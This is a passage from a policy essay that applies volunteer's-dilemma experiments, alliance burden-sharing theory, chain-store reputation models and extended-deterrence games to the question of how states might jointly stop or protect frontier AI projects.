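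The volunteer's dilemma predicts that in larger groups, each member is less likely to volunteer and the group is more likely to end up with no volunteer. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested both predictions with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people over 20 rounds. Each member received 1 if anyone volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 that each member gained when someone volunteered.

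As the first prediction said, people in the experiment volunteered less in larger groups. Contrary to the second, the larger groups failed less often. *Application*, a later re-analysis of the data, gives volunteer rates from a statistical model that closely reproduces the original estimates. The last column of the table shows the failure rates that those estimates imply.

| Group size | Volunteer rate in theory | Volunteer rate in the fitted model | Failure rate in theory | Failure rate in the fitted model |
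|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The fitted model assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed this approach in 1995, and *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* (Goeree and Holt 2005) applied it to the volunteer's dilemma and similar games. Such errors pull everyone's volunteer rate towards 50%. In a large group, where the theoretical rate is low, they raise the rate and make it more likely that the group gets the one volunteer it needs.

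Another explanation is that people differ in how willing they are to help. In an experiment in Campos-Mercade's *The Volunteer’s Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (2020), a victim with one, two or four bystanders steadily lost money until a bystander paid to stop the loss. Individuals in larger groups waited longer and helped less, yet their victims got help sooner and more often. About 30% of participants never helped. The chance that no bystander is willing to help is therefore about 30% with one bystander, but less than 1% with four chosen at random.

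*When are groups less moral than individuals?* (2020), also by Campos-Mercade, generalizes this: one individual is more likely than a group to produce the good outcome if most people are willing to make the personal sacrifice, and less likely if most are unwilling. Probably few governments would be willing to attack a nuclear-armed state over its AI research, so having more potential enforcers might help by making it more likely that at least one is willing.

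Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I’ll do it*, tested much larger groups. She had 648 people decide once whether to volunteer, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Each person received €10 if anyone in their group volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8. When it cost €5, 31% of people volunteered in groups of three and between 20% and 23% in the larger groups. At least one person volunteered in 67% of the groups of three at €5, and in 41% at €8. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, but there was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost.

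All this weakens the claim that no state will act when many could enforce. But a student risking €8 is a poor proxy for a government risking missile strikes. Some people also enjoy volunteering, which one version of Goeree and colleagues' model allows for, but few governments would enjoy volunteering to enforce.

The finding about delay may apply more readily to states. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of groups succeeded, and about two-thirds of those did so in the last moments. States trying to stop an AI project might also delay, but without knowing when their time will run out.

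### NATO and the sharing of burdens

Alliances offer evidence about real governments. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser set out the standard theory in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). If defence against a common enemy protects every member, the largest member will buy a lot of it for its own sake. Smaller members then already have most of the protection they want, so they spend little. The largest member carries a disproportionate share of the spending, and the alliance as a whole spends less than would be best.

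In 1964, NATO members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their national product on defence. The United States spent 9.0%, West Germany 5.5% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across 14 members, the rank correlation between economic size and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Portugal, the main exception, had one of the smallest economies but spent 7.7%, much of it on colonial wars in Africa that did little for its allies.

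Later tests gave weaker support. Todd Sandler and John Forbes's *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO* (1980) argued that military spending also buys benefits that a country keeps for itself, and that these grew as NATO came to rely more on conventional forces. It found that burdens matched benefits more closely after the mid-1960s. Joshua Alley's *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (2021) examined many alliances and found little evidence that economically larger members consistently spend more.

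Private benefits could matter in AI enforcement too. A state that steals a model's weights before disabling the data centre gains something the other states do not, so it has less reason to wait for them to act. The theory also suggests that a very unequal group may enforce better than an equal one, because one member has enough at stake to act alone.

NATO has tried to limit free-riding with spending targets. Three members met the guideline of 2% of national output when NATO adopted it in 2014, and by NATO's estimate every member with armed forces met it in 2025. In June 2025 the allies set a new goal of 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related spending such as infrastructure. Spain immediately said it could meet its military commitments with 2.1%. The targets carry no formal penalty, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine and American threats to withdraw protection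 probably explain much of the increase in spending. Spending is also an imperfect guide to enforcement, since a government can buy more weapons and still refuse to use them.

### The unilateralist's curse

The discussion so far has assumed that every state agrees the project is dangerous. If they disagree, the most alarmed state can decide for all of them by acting alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can take an action alone, the action happens if even one member overestimates its value enough to take it, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a member.

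Suppose each state has a 5% chance of misjudging a harmless project as intolerable and striking it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N states strikes is 1 − 0.95^N. That is about 10% with two states, 23% with five and 40% with ten.

Shared intelligence could make the errors less independent. If all ten states relied on the same report and made the same mistake, the chance of mistaken enforcement would stay at 5%. Requiring a second state to agree would also help, because with ten states and independent errors, at least two are wrong only about 9% of the time. But requiring two enforcers brings back the danger that no state acts against a real violation.

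Bostrom and colleagues suggest that group members discuss the evidence before acting, or defer to a common decision rule. A member that can do neither should consider why nobody else has acted. A government about to strike alone might take the others' restraint as evidence that it has misread the project. But it can't tell from their restraint alone whether they disagree with it or, as in the volunteer's dilemma, agree and are waiting for it to act.

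How much a state loses by retaliating helps determine which failure is more likely. Suppose ten states behave as the volunteer's dilemma predicts. All ten recognise a real violation, but each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmless project for one. A state that makes this mistake assumes the others have seen the same thing.

| Cost of striking, as a share of the benefit | Nobody stops a real violation | Somebody strikes a harmless project |
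|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 4% |
| 10% | 8% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Zero | 0% | 40% |

When a strike is risky for the state that launches it, even states that wrongly believe it is justified tend to leave it to others. Too little enforcement is therefore more likely with actions such as missile strikes on data centres, where retaliation would be severe, the enforcer is easy to identify and several states must take part. Too much is more likely with actions such as covert cyberattacks on ambiguous research, where sabotage is easy and deniable, any state can act alone and the evidence is unclear. A group of states could then suffer constant minor sabotage and still fail to stop the one project they all feared.

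The experiments suggest that the table understates the chance of a strike, since people in large groups volunteered more than theory predicted. If so, real violations are more likely to be stopped, but states running harmless projects are also more likely to be struck.

### A designated enforcer

Groups can avoid the volunteer's dilemma when everyone knows who should act. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, had groups decide whether to punish someone who had broken a norm. When all members faced the same cost, each was less likely to punish in larger groups. When one member could punish more cheaply, the groups tended to leave the job to that person without discussing it.

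This is encouraging because standard theory can predict the opposite. If the burden of striking equals 20% of the benefit for one state and 80% for another, then in their mixed equilibrium the first strikes only 20% of the time and the second 80%. Each must abstain often enough to keep the other indifferent between striking and abstaining, so the state with the lighter burden strikes less often. Diekmann's *Cooperation in an asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game* found that players' actual behaviour contradicted the mixed equilibrium and better fitted the idea that they settle on an obvious choice.

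A sole enforcer would also reduce mistaken strikes, provided that the other states hold back. In the example with a 5% error rate, one state acting alone strikes a harmless project 5% of the time, compared with a 40% chance that at least one of ten states does.

The obvious candidates to act as enforcer for AI are the United States and China, which have powerful cyber forces and nuclear arsenals that discourage retaliation. But they are also the most likely challengers, and neither would sabotage itself. If there is a single enforcer, a challenger also has only one state to frighten or bribe. Naming a backup would help, but the first state might then wait for the backup to step in. Proposals for a middle-power coalition or a US-China-led agreement would give the job to a group, which would still have to decide which member acts.

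### Sharing the cost

*Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) models volunteers who split the cost equally. With c at half of b, the failure rate is 11% with two states, 22% with five and 25% with ten, compared with 25%, 42% and 46% when each enforcer bears the full cost. The failure rate still rises with the size of the group, but it never exceeds about 28%. The chance of a strike therefore stays above the two-thirds needed to deter the challenger in the example, however many states there are.

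A questionnaire tested the idea on 465 students in Bern, in groups of two, four and eight. Success was worth 100 points to each member, and volunteering cost 40 or 80 points. Sharing the cost made people more willing to volunteer, although the model's exact predictions fitted the results badly.

Sharing the cost works better still if allies also reduce the total. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), each volunteer's cost falls exponentially as others join. Larger groups then become more likely to act if the initial cost is low enough. This might describe a joint cyber operation in which each state attacks a different part of a project, or a coalition so broad that the challenger cannot punish every member.

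States that act together can share the financial cost more easily than the harm from retaliation. Other governments paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion that the 1991 Gulf War cost the United States, but nobody could have taken over a share of the casualties in the same way. A challenger could also retaliate against only one member of a coalition, so that members face a lottery over who is harmed. Weesie and Franzen show that a cautious state would be less willing to join under such a lottery than if everyone suffered equally. They add that people often take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, so a lottery might work better than equal shares when the aim is to prevent harm.

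States would also have to form the coalition and keep it together. In an experiment reported in *Voluntary Partnerships for Equally Sharing Contribution Costs* (Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues, 2025), people did not always form partnerships even when doing so would have helped them, and partners often contributed less than they could. Repeated dealings may help. In *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, Amir, Liu and colleagues conclude that a coalition of all the players is best overall, considering efficiency, fairness and the scope for tacit cooperation. That scope is smallest with two volunteers and grows as more join. But states may get only one chance to stop a bid for superintelligence, so the promise of future cooperation could give them little reason to contribute.

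### Penalties for states that stand aside

A coalition could instead punish members that abstain, perhaps by cutting off their access to chips or shared AI systems. In the volunteer's dilemma, a penalty f on each abstainer has the same effect on behaviour as reducing the cost of acting from c to c − f. If b is 100, c is 50 and f is 40, the chance that none of ten states acts falls from 46% to 8%.

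But reducing the burden of enforcement also leads to more mistaken strikes. In the same example, a penalty of 40 for not striking raises the chance that at least one state attacks a harmless project from 4% to 11%. If the penalty exceeds what a state loses by acting, all ten states attack even though one would have been enough, and the challenger has to fight ten wars. It would be safer to penalize states for refusing to join an operation the coalition has already approved than for failing to strike on their own initiative.

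Somebody also has to impose the penalty, and each member would again rather leave that to the others. A permanent institution could do it, but states would have to create one first. Earlier experiments had shown that institutions that could sanction members or enforce cooperation helped small groups cooperate. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) tested whether people would voluntarily set up such institutions. When group size rose from four people to eight or twelve, the groups almost never formed one. A sanctioning system for AI might therefore have a better chance if three or four powerful states founded it and others joined later.

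## Reputation when many challengers watch

Having many potential challengers could strengthen a threat, even though having many potential enforcers can weaken it. Striking one forbidden project shows other potential challengers what to expect, so a defender might launch a strike that would not be worthwhile just to stop that project.

The American strategist Thomas Schelling called this the interdependence of commitments. He argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the United States had to respond to the Soviet Union in one place because Moscow would otherwise doubt its threats elsewhere. If Washington let the Soviets have California, they would reasonably expect to get Texas too. This logic can make a place worth defending even if it has little value of its own. In 1958 American officials had no real wish to take risks for Quemoy, a small Nationalist-held island just off the Chinese mainland,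 but they worried about what Beijing would conclude if the United States backed down.

The reputation that mattered most to Schelling was the one the United States had with Soviet and Chinese leaders. He thought that losing it would be far worse than looking cowardly to Europeans, Latin Americans or Asians. His emphasis was narrower than the common summary of the argument, which is that giving way to one challenger invites others. He also warned that a government that made solemn commitments everywhere would weaken all of them.

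### The chain-store paradox

Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, showed that the argument is harder to justify than it looks. He imagined a chain with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. In any single town the chain would rather share, but it seems sensible to fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

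In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the competitor there opens its shop whatever happened before. In the 19th town, the chain therefore has nothing to gain from a price war, because it cannot influence the 20th competitor. It shares again, and the 19th competitor opens its shop too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town and so on back to the first, so the chain never fights and deters nobody. A defender with a known number of challengers would be in the same position. In a 1974 working paper on the game, Selten described the clash between this logic and plausible behaviour as disturbing, and suggested that explaining how people really act would require a theory of limited rationality.

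Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Milgrom and Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, both from 1982, resolved the paradox while still assuming rational players. In both, the challengers are slightly unsure what the defender wants. The defender is probably soft, meaning it would rather yield than fight in any single case, but it might be tough and prefer to fight. A soft defender then has a reason to fight early, because yielding once would prove it is soft.

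Suppose a challenger gains 0.5 if the defender yields, loses 0.5 if the defender fights, and gets nothing by staying out. The challenger will enter if the chance of a fight is below 50%. All the challengers start by believing there is a 1% chance that the defender is tough.

- With one challenger left, a soft defender yields, so the chance of a fight is only 1%.
- With two left, a soft defender sometimes fights as a bluff. If it always did so, a fight would reveal nothing, and the last challenger would enter anyway. It therefore bluffs just often enough that a fight raises the last challenger's estimate of its toughness to 50%, which leaves that challenger undecided. For this to happen, the total chance of a fight must be 2%.
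- With three left, a fight has to raise the estimate only to 25%, because at that level the next challenger would already face an even chance of a fight. A soft defender can bluff more often, and the total chance of a fight is 4%.

The chance keeps doubling as the number of remaining challengers grows. The table shows what a challenger would do if nobody had entered before it.

| Challengers left, including this one | Chance of a fight | Challenger's choice |
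|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Enter |
| 2 | 2% | Enter |
| 3 | 4% | Enter |
| 4 | 8% | Enter |
| 5 | 16% | Enter |
| 6 | 32% | Enter |
| 7 | 64% | Stay out |
| 8 or more | 100% | Stay out |

Suppose a challenger gains b by entering unopposed and loses 1 − b in a fight. With n challengers left, the next one stays out if the chance that the defender is tough exceeds b^n. If b is 0.5 and that chance is 0.01, the next challenger stays out when seven or more are left, since 0.5^7 is about 0.008, but enters when six are left, since 0.5^6 is about 0.016. So with 20 challengers, the first 14 stay out even though the defender is almost certainly soft. In this model, having more challengers strengthens the threat, contrary to the common view that deterrence always gets harder as the number of parties grows.

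Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that every challenger could know that the defender is soft and still stay out, provided that each is unsure whether the others know. The defender might then fight to preserve that doubt. Such doubt is realistic among many states, since governments rarely know exactly what other governments' intelligence services have concluded.

The threat grows stronger with the number of future challenges, even if they all come from the same challenger. Kreps and Wilson get the same result when one rival has many chances to enter. But a rival that keeps coming back may also want a reputation for toughness. If each side is unsure about the other, both may keep fighting at a loss in the hope that the other gives up first. A state with only one chance to enter has no such reason to persist, so a defender might more easily deter 20 states with one chance each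 than one state with 20 chances.

The defender also has to care about the future. Suppose a soft defender gains twice as much from being left alone for one round as it loses from a fight. If it values the next round less than a third as much as the present one, it will yield to the first challenger that enters.

### Evidence from disputes between states

Two books found little sign that leaders judge their opponents in this way. Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) examined crises before the First World War. Daryl Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examined how Nazi leaders assessed Britain and France in the 1930s and how American officials assessed the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and found no evidence that either group predicted its opponents' behaviour from their record of backing down. Both books concluded that power and the interests at stake explained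 much more of these judgments. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions about Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important regions, which counts against the broad version of Schelling's claim.

In Mercer's psychological explanation, leaders tend to attribute an adversary's backing down to the circumstances, so they don't expect it to back down next time. When it stands firm, they are more likely to attribute this to its character. An adversary could then earn a reputation for being tough but not for being weak.

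These case studies rely on what leaders said during crises, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argue that this evidence comes too late. By then, leaders have already used the opponent's record to judge its interests and are concentrating on new information such as troop movements. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister took Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia as evidence that it would not fight for a colony. A historian who read only the discussions after the invasion would have missed this. Crises are also a biased sample, because a challenger deterred by the defender's reputation does not start one.

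Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore examined how often states faced new challenges, using records of 2,332 military threats, displays of force and clashes between 1816 and 2001. They gave a state a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and a good one if it had fought and won. Both kinds of reputation faded over ten years. The table shows their main results.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
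|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

The 60% figure matters most for a defender with many challengers, because it concerns states that had only watched. These states do seem to learn from others' disputes, but less than the state that won the concession. There was little sign that yielding on one issue led to challenges on others. States that had yielded over something other than territory faced slightly more territorial challenges, but the difference might have been due to chance. A change of leader did not erase a state's reputation for yielding.

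These are correlations, and a state might both back down and attract challengers because it is weak. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military and economic strength and for how many disputes the state had recently been in. The link remained when they compared each pair of states with itself in different years. These checks make a common cause less likely but can't rule it out, since a state's weakness can change from year to year. Most pairs of states have no dispute in a typical year, so even a doubled chance of one is usually small.

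### Evidence from separatists and surveys

Separatism is a closer match to the chain-store game, since one government may face several ethnic groups that might each demand autonomy. Barbara Walter's *Building Reputation* (2006) argued that governments with more potential challengers would concede less to look strong. Walter measured future challengers by the number of ethnic groups in a country, and graded each government's response to a movement on a four-point scale from no concession to independence. In her statistical model, governments in countries with more groups appeared to concede less (coefficient −0.10, standard error 0.05).

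Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, found 450 movements for the years in which Walter's source listed 148. Walter's source also overrepresented movements that had turned violent, which made up 55% of its list but 30% of the new one. When Sambanis and colleagues reran Walter's model on two versions of the corrected data, the coefficient shrank to −0.04 and −0.01, each with a standard error of 0.04, so neither estimate is reliably different from zero.

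This removes much of the support for Walter's finding, but it does not show that governments ignore reputation. An estimate of −0.04 with that much uncertainty is compatible with her −0.10. The number of ethnic groups is also a crude measure of future challengers, because many groups will never demand autonomy. If reputation worked as well as it does in Kreps and Wilson's model, some governments would have deterred every potential movement, and even a complete list of movements would leave out these successes.

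Survey experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change a country's record and hold everything else constant. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran two, one with an abstract scenario and one about a conflict between the United States and Iran. Respondents attached large reputations to countries and moderate ones to leaders, and a leader's record mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo found that members of the American public considered a country's past actions along with its military capabilities and its stake in the dispute.

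The same three researchers also surveyed members of the Israeli parliament, who, like the Israeli public, took public threats and troop movements as signs of resolve. That experiment tested signals sent during a crisis, so it gives only indirect evidence about reputations from earlier crises. Respondents in all these surveys knew little beyond what the researchers told them. A government with detailed intelligence on a rival's forces and interests would probably give less weight to the rival's past behavior.

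Much of the disagreement comes from studies asking different questions about reputation. Press asked whether leaders in a crisis reasoned from an opponent's past retreats. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo asked whether retreats were followed by more challenges, and Walter asked whether governments acted as if they expected this. Leaders may rarely mention an opponent's record even though it affects who gets challenged, and governments may make concessions despite that effect because fighting would be too damaging. On balance, the evidence supports a modest version of Schelling's claim. Backing down seems to invite further challenges over the same issue, mainly from the same rival and to a lesser extent from onlookers.

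### Building a reputation for stopping AI projects

No state has yet openly attacked another state's frontier AI project, so any reputation for doing so would have to start with the first few cases. The chain-store model suggests that the size of the prize would make this difficult. With the challenger's original values of 100 for winning, 40 for restraint and 10 after a strike, b is two-thirds, and challengers who see a 1% chance that the defender is tough stay out only while at least 12 challenges remain. If winning is worth 1,000 instead, at least 150 challenges must remain, and even if challengers see a 10% chance that the defender is tough, at least 75 must remain.

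Few states could make even one serious bid for superintelligence, so a reputation that starts from so little belief that the defender is tough is unlikely to deter them. A defender that fears the project enough to fight over it would already be tough, but it would have to convince the challenger of that. Reputation could be more effective at deterring smaller violations, such as running a forbidden experiment or evading an inspection, because more parties could commit them, they could do so more often, and each would gain less.

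The challengers in the model also enter one at a time, after seeing what happened to the others. Several AI projects could cross a red line within a few months of each other, before any of them could learn from a strike on another. If governments expected the first successful project to decide the contest, a soft defender would also have little reason to accept losses to build a reputation it might never use.

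AI challengers also differ from one another much more than the shops in Selten's story do. Some states might prefer to race even if they were certain to face a strike. Each time one did, a soft defender would have to accept the losses of a fight or reveal that it was soft. If the defender gains twice as much from being left alone as it loses in a fight, fighting is worthwhile over a long series of challenges as long as fewer than two-thirds come from such states. If it loses ten times as much in a fight as it gains from being left alone, the limit falls to about 9%. A defender that expected nuclear-armed rivals to retaliate could face losses that large.

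A defender could save money by striking only weak challengers, but onlookers would notice. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the defender would strike anyone, a 40% chance that it would strike only states that can't hit back hard, and a 50% chance that it would strike nobody. A middle power then expects a 50% chance of being struck, and a nuclear-armed rival expects a 10% chance. If the defender sabotages a middle power's project, these figures rise to 100% and 20%. If it then leaves a nuclear-armed rival's project alone, the rival's figure drops to zero. The defender has frightened the other middle powers, but also given them a reason to seek nuclear weapons or a powerful protector.

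Secrecy makes any reputation harder to build. Suppose onlookers think there is a 10% chance that the defender would sabotage a certain project, and a 30% chance that the project would fail without sabotage. If sabotage always works, news of a failure raises their estimate that the defender sabotaged it to only 27%, whereas an open admission would raise it to 100%. They may not even hear of the failure, because the victim has reasons to hide it. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that a player can't maintain a false reputation for toughness forever when others can see its actions only imperfectly.

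The covert methods at the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder are the least likely to provoke retaliation, but other states also learn the least from them. Israel faced the same trade-off with nuclear reactors. It openly bombed one in Iraq in 1981, which did not stop Syria from secretly building its own. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007 but did not officially acknowledge the strike until 2018, partly to let the Syrian government avoid retaliating. The silence may have prevented a war, but it also made the strike less useful as a public warning. The Iraqi case suggests that even after an open strike, other states may hide their projects better instead of giving them up.

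Reputation could still reduce free-riding among enforcers because, like stolen model weights, it benefits only the state that strikes. In the ten-state volunteer's dilemma where a striker loses half of what each state gains from a strike, a reputation worth 30% of that gain would cut the chance that nobody acts from 46% to 17%. But a state that wants a reputation has less reason to care whether its target is dangerous. It may choose a weak country with a harmless project because that is the easiest place to show resolve, even though the strike would do little to impress a stronger rival.

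## Protecting allies' AI projects

A weak country that fears such a strike can look for a powerful ally that will threaten to punish anyone who sabotages its AI project. Strategists call this extended deterrence. The threat could protect a harmless project from mistaken or opportunistic strikes, but it could also shield the kind of project that MAIM aims to stop.

### Why a promise to an ally is harder to believe

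A state's threat to fight back is harder to believe when it protects an ally than when it protects the state itself, because the state has to risk its own cities for someone else's. *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) describes the Cold War doubt about whether the United States would sacrifice New York or Washington to protect Paris or Bonn.

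Suppose that a state would lose 50 units of value by confronting a rival. It would do so to save its own leading AI project, worth 80 units to it, but not to save an ally's project worth only 20. It might still protect the ally's project if it expected the ally to leave the alliance otherwise, and if the alliance were worth another 40. Its promise to protect the project would then be credible more because of the alliance's value than the project's.

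A firmer promise is easier to believe but may embolden the ally. In 1914 Germany gave Austria-Hungary unconditional support, which weakened Austria's interest in settling its conflict with Serbia. An ally that felt equally safe might automate its AI research when it would otherwise have held back. Guarantors have sometimes deterred the enemy and restrained the ally at once. Germany's 1879 defensive alliance with Austria-Hungary discouraged a Russian attack while encouraging Austria to settle with Russia over the Balkans, and by 1881 all three were partners. The United States has tried something similar by staying vague about the conditions under which it would defend Taiwan.

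Benson and colleagues (2013) argue that emboldening an ally can prevent war, because an attacker may leave a country alone if outside help makes that country more willing to fight. Trager's *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* adds that even a secret promise can convey information. A promise that emboldens an ally makes the guarantor more likely to have to fight, so the guarantor has reason not to make it lightly, and an adversary can sometimes infer the promise from the ally's stubbornness.

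Both arguments fit an ally defending an ordinary AI industry. They are less reassuring if the rival fears the project itself, because the ally would then show its new boldness by pursuing the research the rival wants to stop.

### A crisis with a guarantor, an ally and a challenger

Zagare and Kilgour model the guarantor's problem as a game. In an AI version, the challenger is a state that wants the ally's project closed:

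1. The challenger demands that the ally close the project, or does nothing.
2. The ally concedes or holds firm.
3. If the ally holds firm, the guarantor supports or abandons it.
4. If the guarantor supports the ally, the challenger backs down or presses on into a conflict. If the guarantor abandons the ally, the ally has to close the project, but it can also leave the alliance.

The table gives the values Zagare and Kilgour assign to each outcome. They assume the guarantor cares little about the disputed issue and a great deal about keeping its ally.

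| Outcome | Guarantor | Ally | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demand | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Ally concedes at once | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Challenger backs down | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Conflict | 1 | 4 | 1 if determined, −1 if hesitant |
| Guarantor abandons the ally, which stays in the alliance | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Guarantor abandons the ally, which leaves the alliance | 0 | 1 if disloyal, −1 if loyal | 8 |

An ally with somewhere else to go gets better protection than one whose loyalty is certain. A guarantor facing a determined challenger gets a payoff of 1 if it supports its ally. If it abandons the ally, it gets 2 if the ally stays and 0 if the ally leaves. It therefore prefers to fight for the ally only if it sees at least a 50% chance that the ally would leave if abandoned. When that condition holds from the start, the ally always holds firm, the guarantor always supports it and the challenger makes no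 demand.

In the model, the situation is most dangerous just below that threshold. If the ally is 48% likely to be disloyal, Zagare and Kilgour's formulas imply that a hesitant challenger still makes no demand, but a determined one does. The ally then concedes at once 4% of the time, the guarantor abandons it 48% of the time, and the two powers fight 48% of the time.

A much weaker guarantee leads to more concessions and less fighting. If the ally is only 10% likely to be disloyal and the challenger is 95% likely to be determined, both types of challenger make the demand. The ally concedes at once about 69% of the time, and conflict follows about 14% of the time. Strengthening a weak guarantee slightly, without making it firm, could therefore make war more likely.

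Zagare and Kilgour use the game to explain Britain's policy before the First World War. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would neither promise to support France nor rule it out, hoping to restrain France and deter Germany. They consider this a reasonable compromise, but one that could not deter a challenger that preferred fighting to backing down. Timothy Crawford had blamed the policy's failure on the other allies available to France and Germany, but Zagare and Kilgour doubt that either country would have behaved very differently without them.

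The ally's threat to leave can also invite a challenge. In an earlier analysis of the same game, *Alignment patterns, crisis bargaining, and extended deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2003) found that this threat can dissuade a challenger that is willing to fight but has only a moderate amount to gain. If the challenger stands to gain a great deal, the threat may instead prompt it to make a demand. A state might therefore start a crisis in the hope of replacing the guarantor as the ally's supplier of chips and models.

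In these models, the challenger's target is always the ally. *Not Only Whether but Whom* (Quackenbush 2006) lets the challenger choose between the ally and the guarantor. The state it attacks concedes or fights, and if it fights, the other state decides whether to join. Deterrence works best when both are reliable partners. If one is more reliable, the challenger attacks that one, because its partner is less likely to come to its aid. So a challenger might attack the data centres of a guarantor that would fight for a small ally but couldn't count on help in return.

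*What Happens After Conceding*, a bachelor's thesis (Vossenberg, 2017), points out that Quackenbush's game omits the possibility of the guarantor retaliating after the ally has conceded. This matters for sabotage because an ally might accept the loss of a data centre and ask its protector to do nothing, while the protector wanted to respond for the sake of its other guarantees.

### The record of guarantees in past crises

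*What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984) examined 54 cases of deterrence from 1900 to 1980. Deterrence succeeded more often when the guarantor and the ally had close economic and political ties, and when the local military balance favoured the guarantor. Formal alliances were not systematically associated with success.

In *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, Huth (1988) used a revised list of 58 cases and found that deterrence was stronger when the guarantor could deny the attacker a quick and decisive victory. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, reports that threats on an ally's behalf succeeded in 34 of these cases (59%).

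Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein rejected most of this evidence. They accepted only 10 of the cases as attempts at deterrence, and at most two of those as successes. In many of the others, they saw too little evidence that the attacker had seriously intended to attack or the guarantor to defend. Huth and Russett had inferred intentions from public statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein considered this unreliable because governments move troops for many reasons.

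Huth and Russett (1990) replied in *Testing Deterrence Theory* that the documents needed to establish intentions often don't exist, and that their critics had no consistent rule for interpreting the ones that do. They also reported that their 1984 statistical model had correctly predicted 78% of outcomes and their 1988 model 84%. The 1988 model did considerably better than predicting success every time, which would have been right in 59% of the 58 cases.

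Fearon offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Challengers choose which crises to start, and only the most determined will confront a guarantor that looks likely to fight. Suppose 100 states are tempted to attack the ally of a credible guarantor, but only 10 start a crisis and 7 attack. Another 100 are tempted to attack the ally of a less credible guarantor, of which 60 start a crisis and 24 attack. The credible guarantor's threats succeed in 30% of its crises and the less credible one's in 60%, yet the credible guarantor's ally suffers far fewer attacks. By discarding cases with less credible threats, Lebow and Stein would have kept the crises in which failure was most likely.

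This explanation is persuasive. A success rate such as 59% covers only cases in which a challenger has already tested a guarantee, so it is little help in estimating how many challenges the guarantee prevented.

The finding about formal alliances is also less secure than it first appeared. Signorino and Tarar (2006) reanalysed Huth's data with a statistical model built from a deterrence game and found that alliances did affect whether deterrence succeeded, as did nuclear weapons, arms transfers and trade.

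*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) compares two ways for a nuclear state to show that it means to protect a friend: making a public promise, which would be embarrassing to break, or stationing nuclear weapons on the friend's territory. According to a summary published by LSE (2014), public alliance commitments were more effective.

Governments that expect an American data centre to protect its host, as they once expected American missiles to, have some reason for doubt. Fuhrmann and Sechser found that even weapons a guarantor deliberately placed abroad did less to protect the host than a public promise did. A company usually chooses a site for its power supply, land and permits, so its data centre is an even weaker sign that its government would fight for the host.

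### What existing guarantees cover

A guarantee could cover an ally's frontier project, the guarantor's data centres on the ally's soil, or supply-chain sites such as chip plants. The guarantor has the most direct reason to protect data centres that its own firms rely on. It also needs foreign chip plants, though its rivals need them too. An ally's independent project may offer the guarantor little, or may compete with its firms.

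Governments wrote most alliance texts around territory, without mentioning AI. The table shows how much the wording varies.

| Text | Area | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty (1949) | Mainly members' territory in Europe and North America | Members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and each takes the action it considers necessary |
| US–Japan security treaty (1960) | Territory under Japanese administration | Each country acts to meet the common danger under its own constitution |
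| Taiwan Relations Act (1979) | Taiwan | The United States supplies defensive arms and maintains its capacity to resist coercion, without promising to fight |
| US agreement with Bahrain (2023) | Bahrain and the United States | The parties consult after external aggression and decide on a response |
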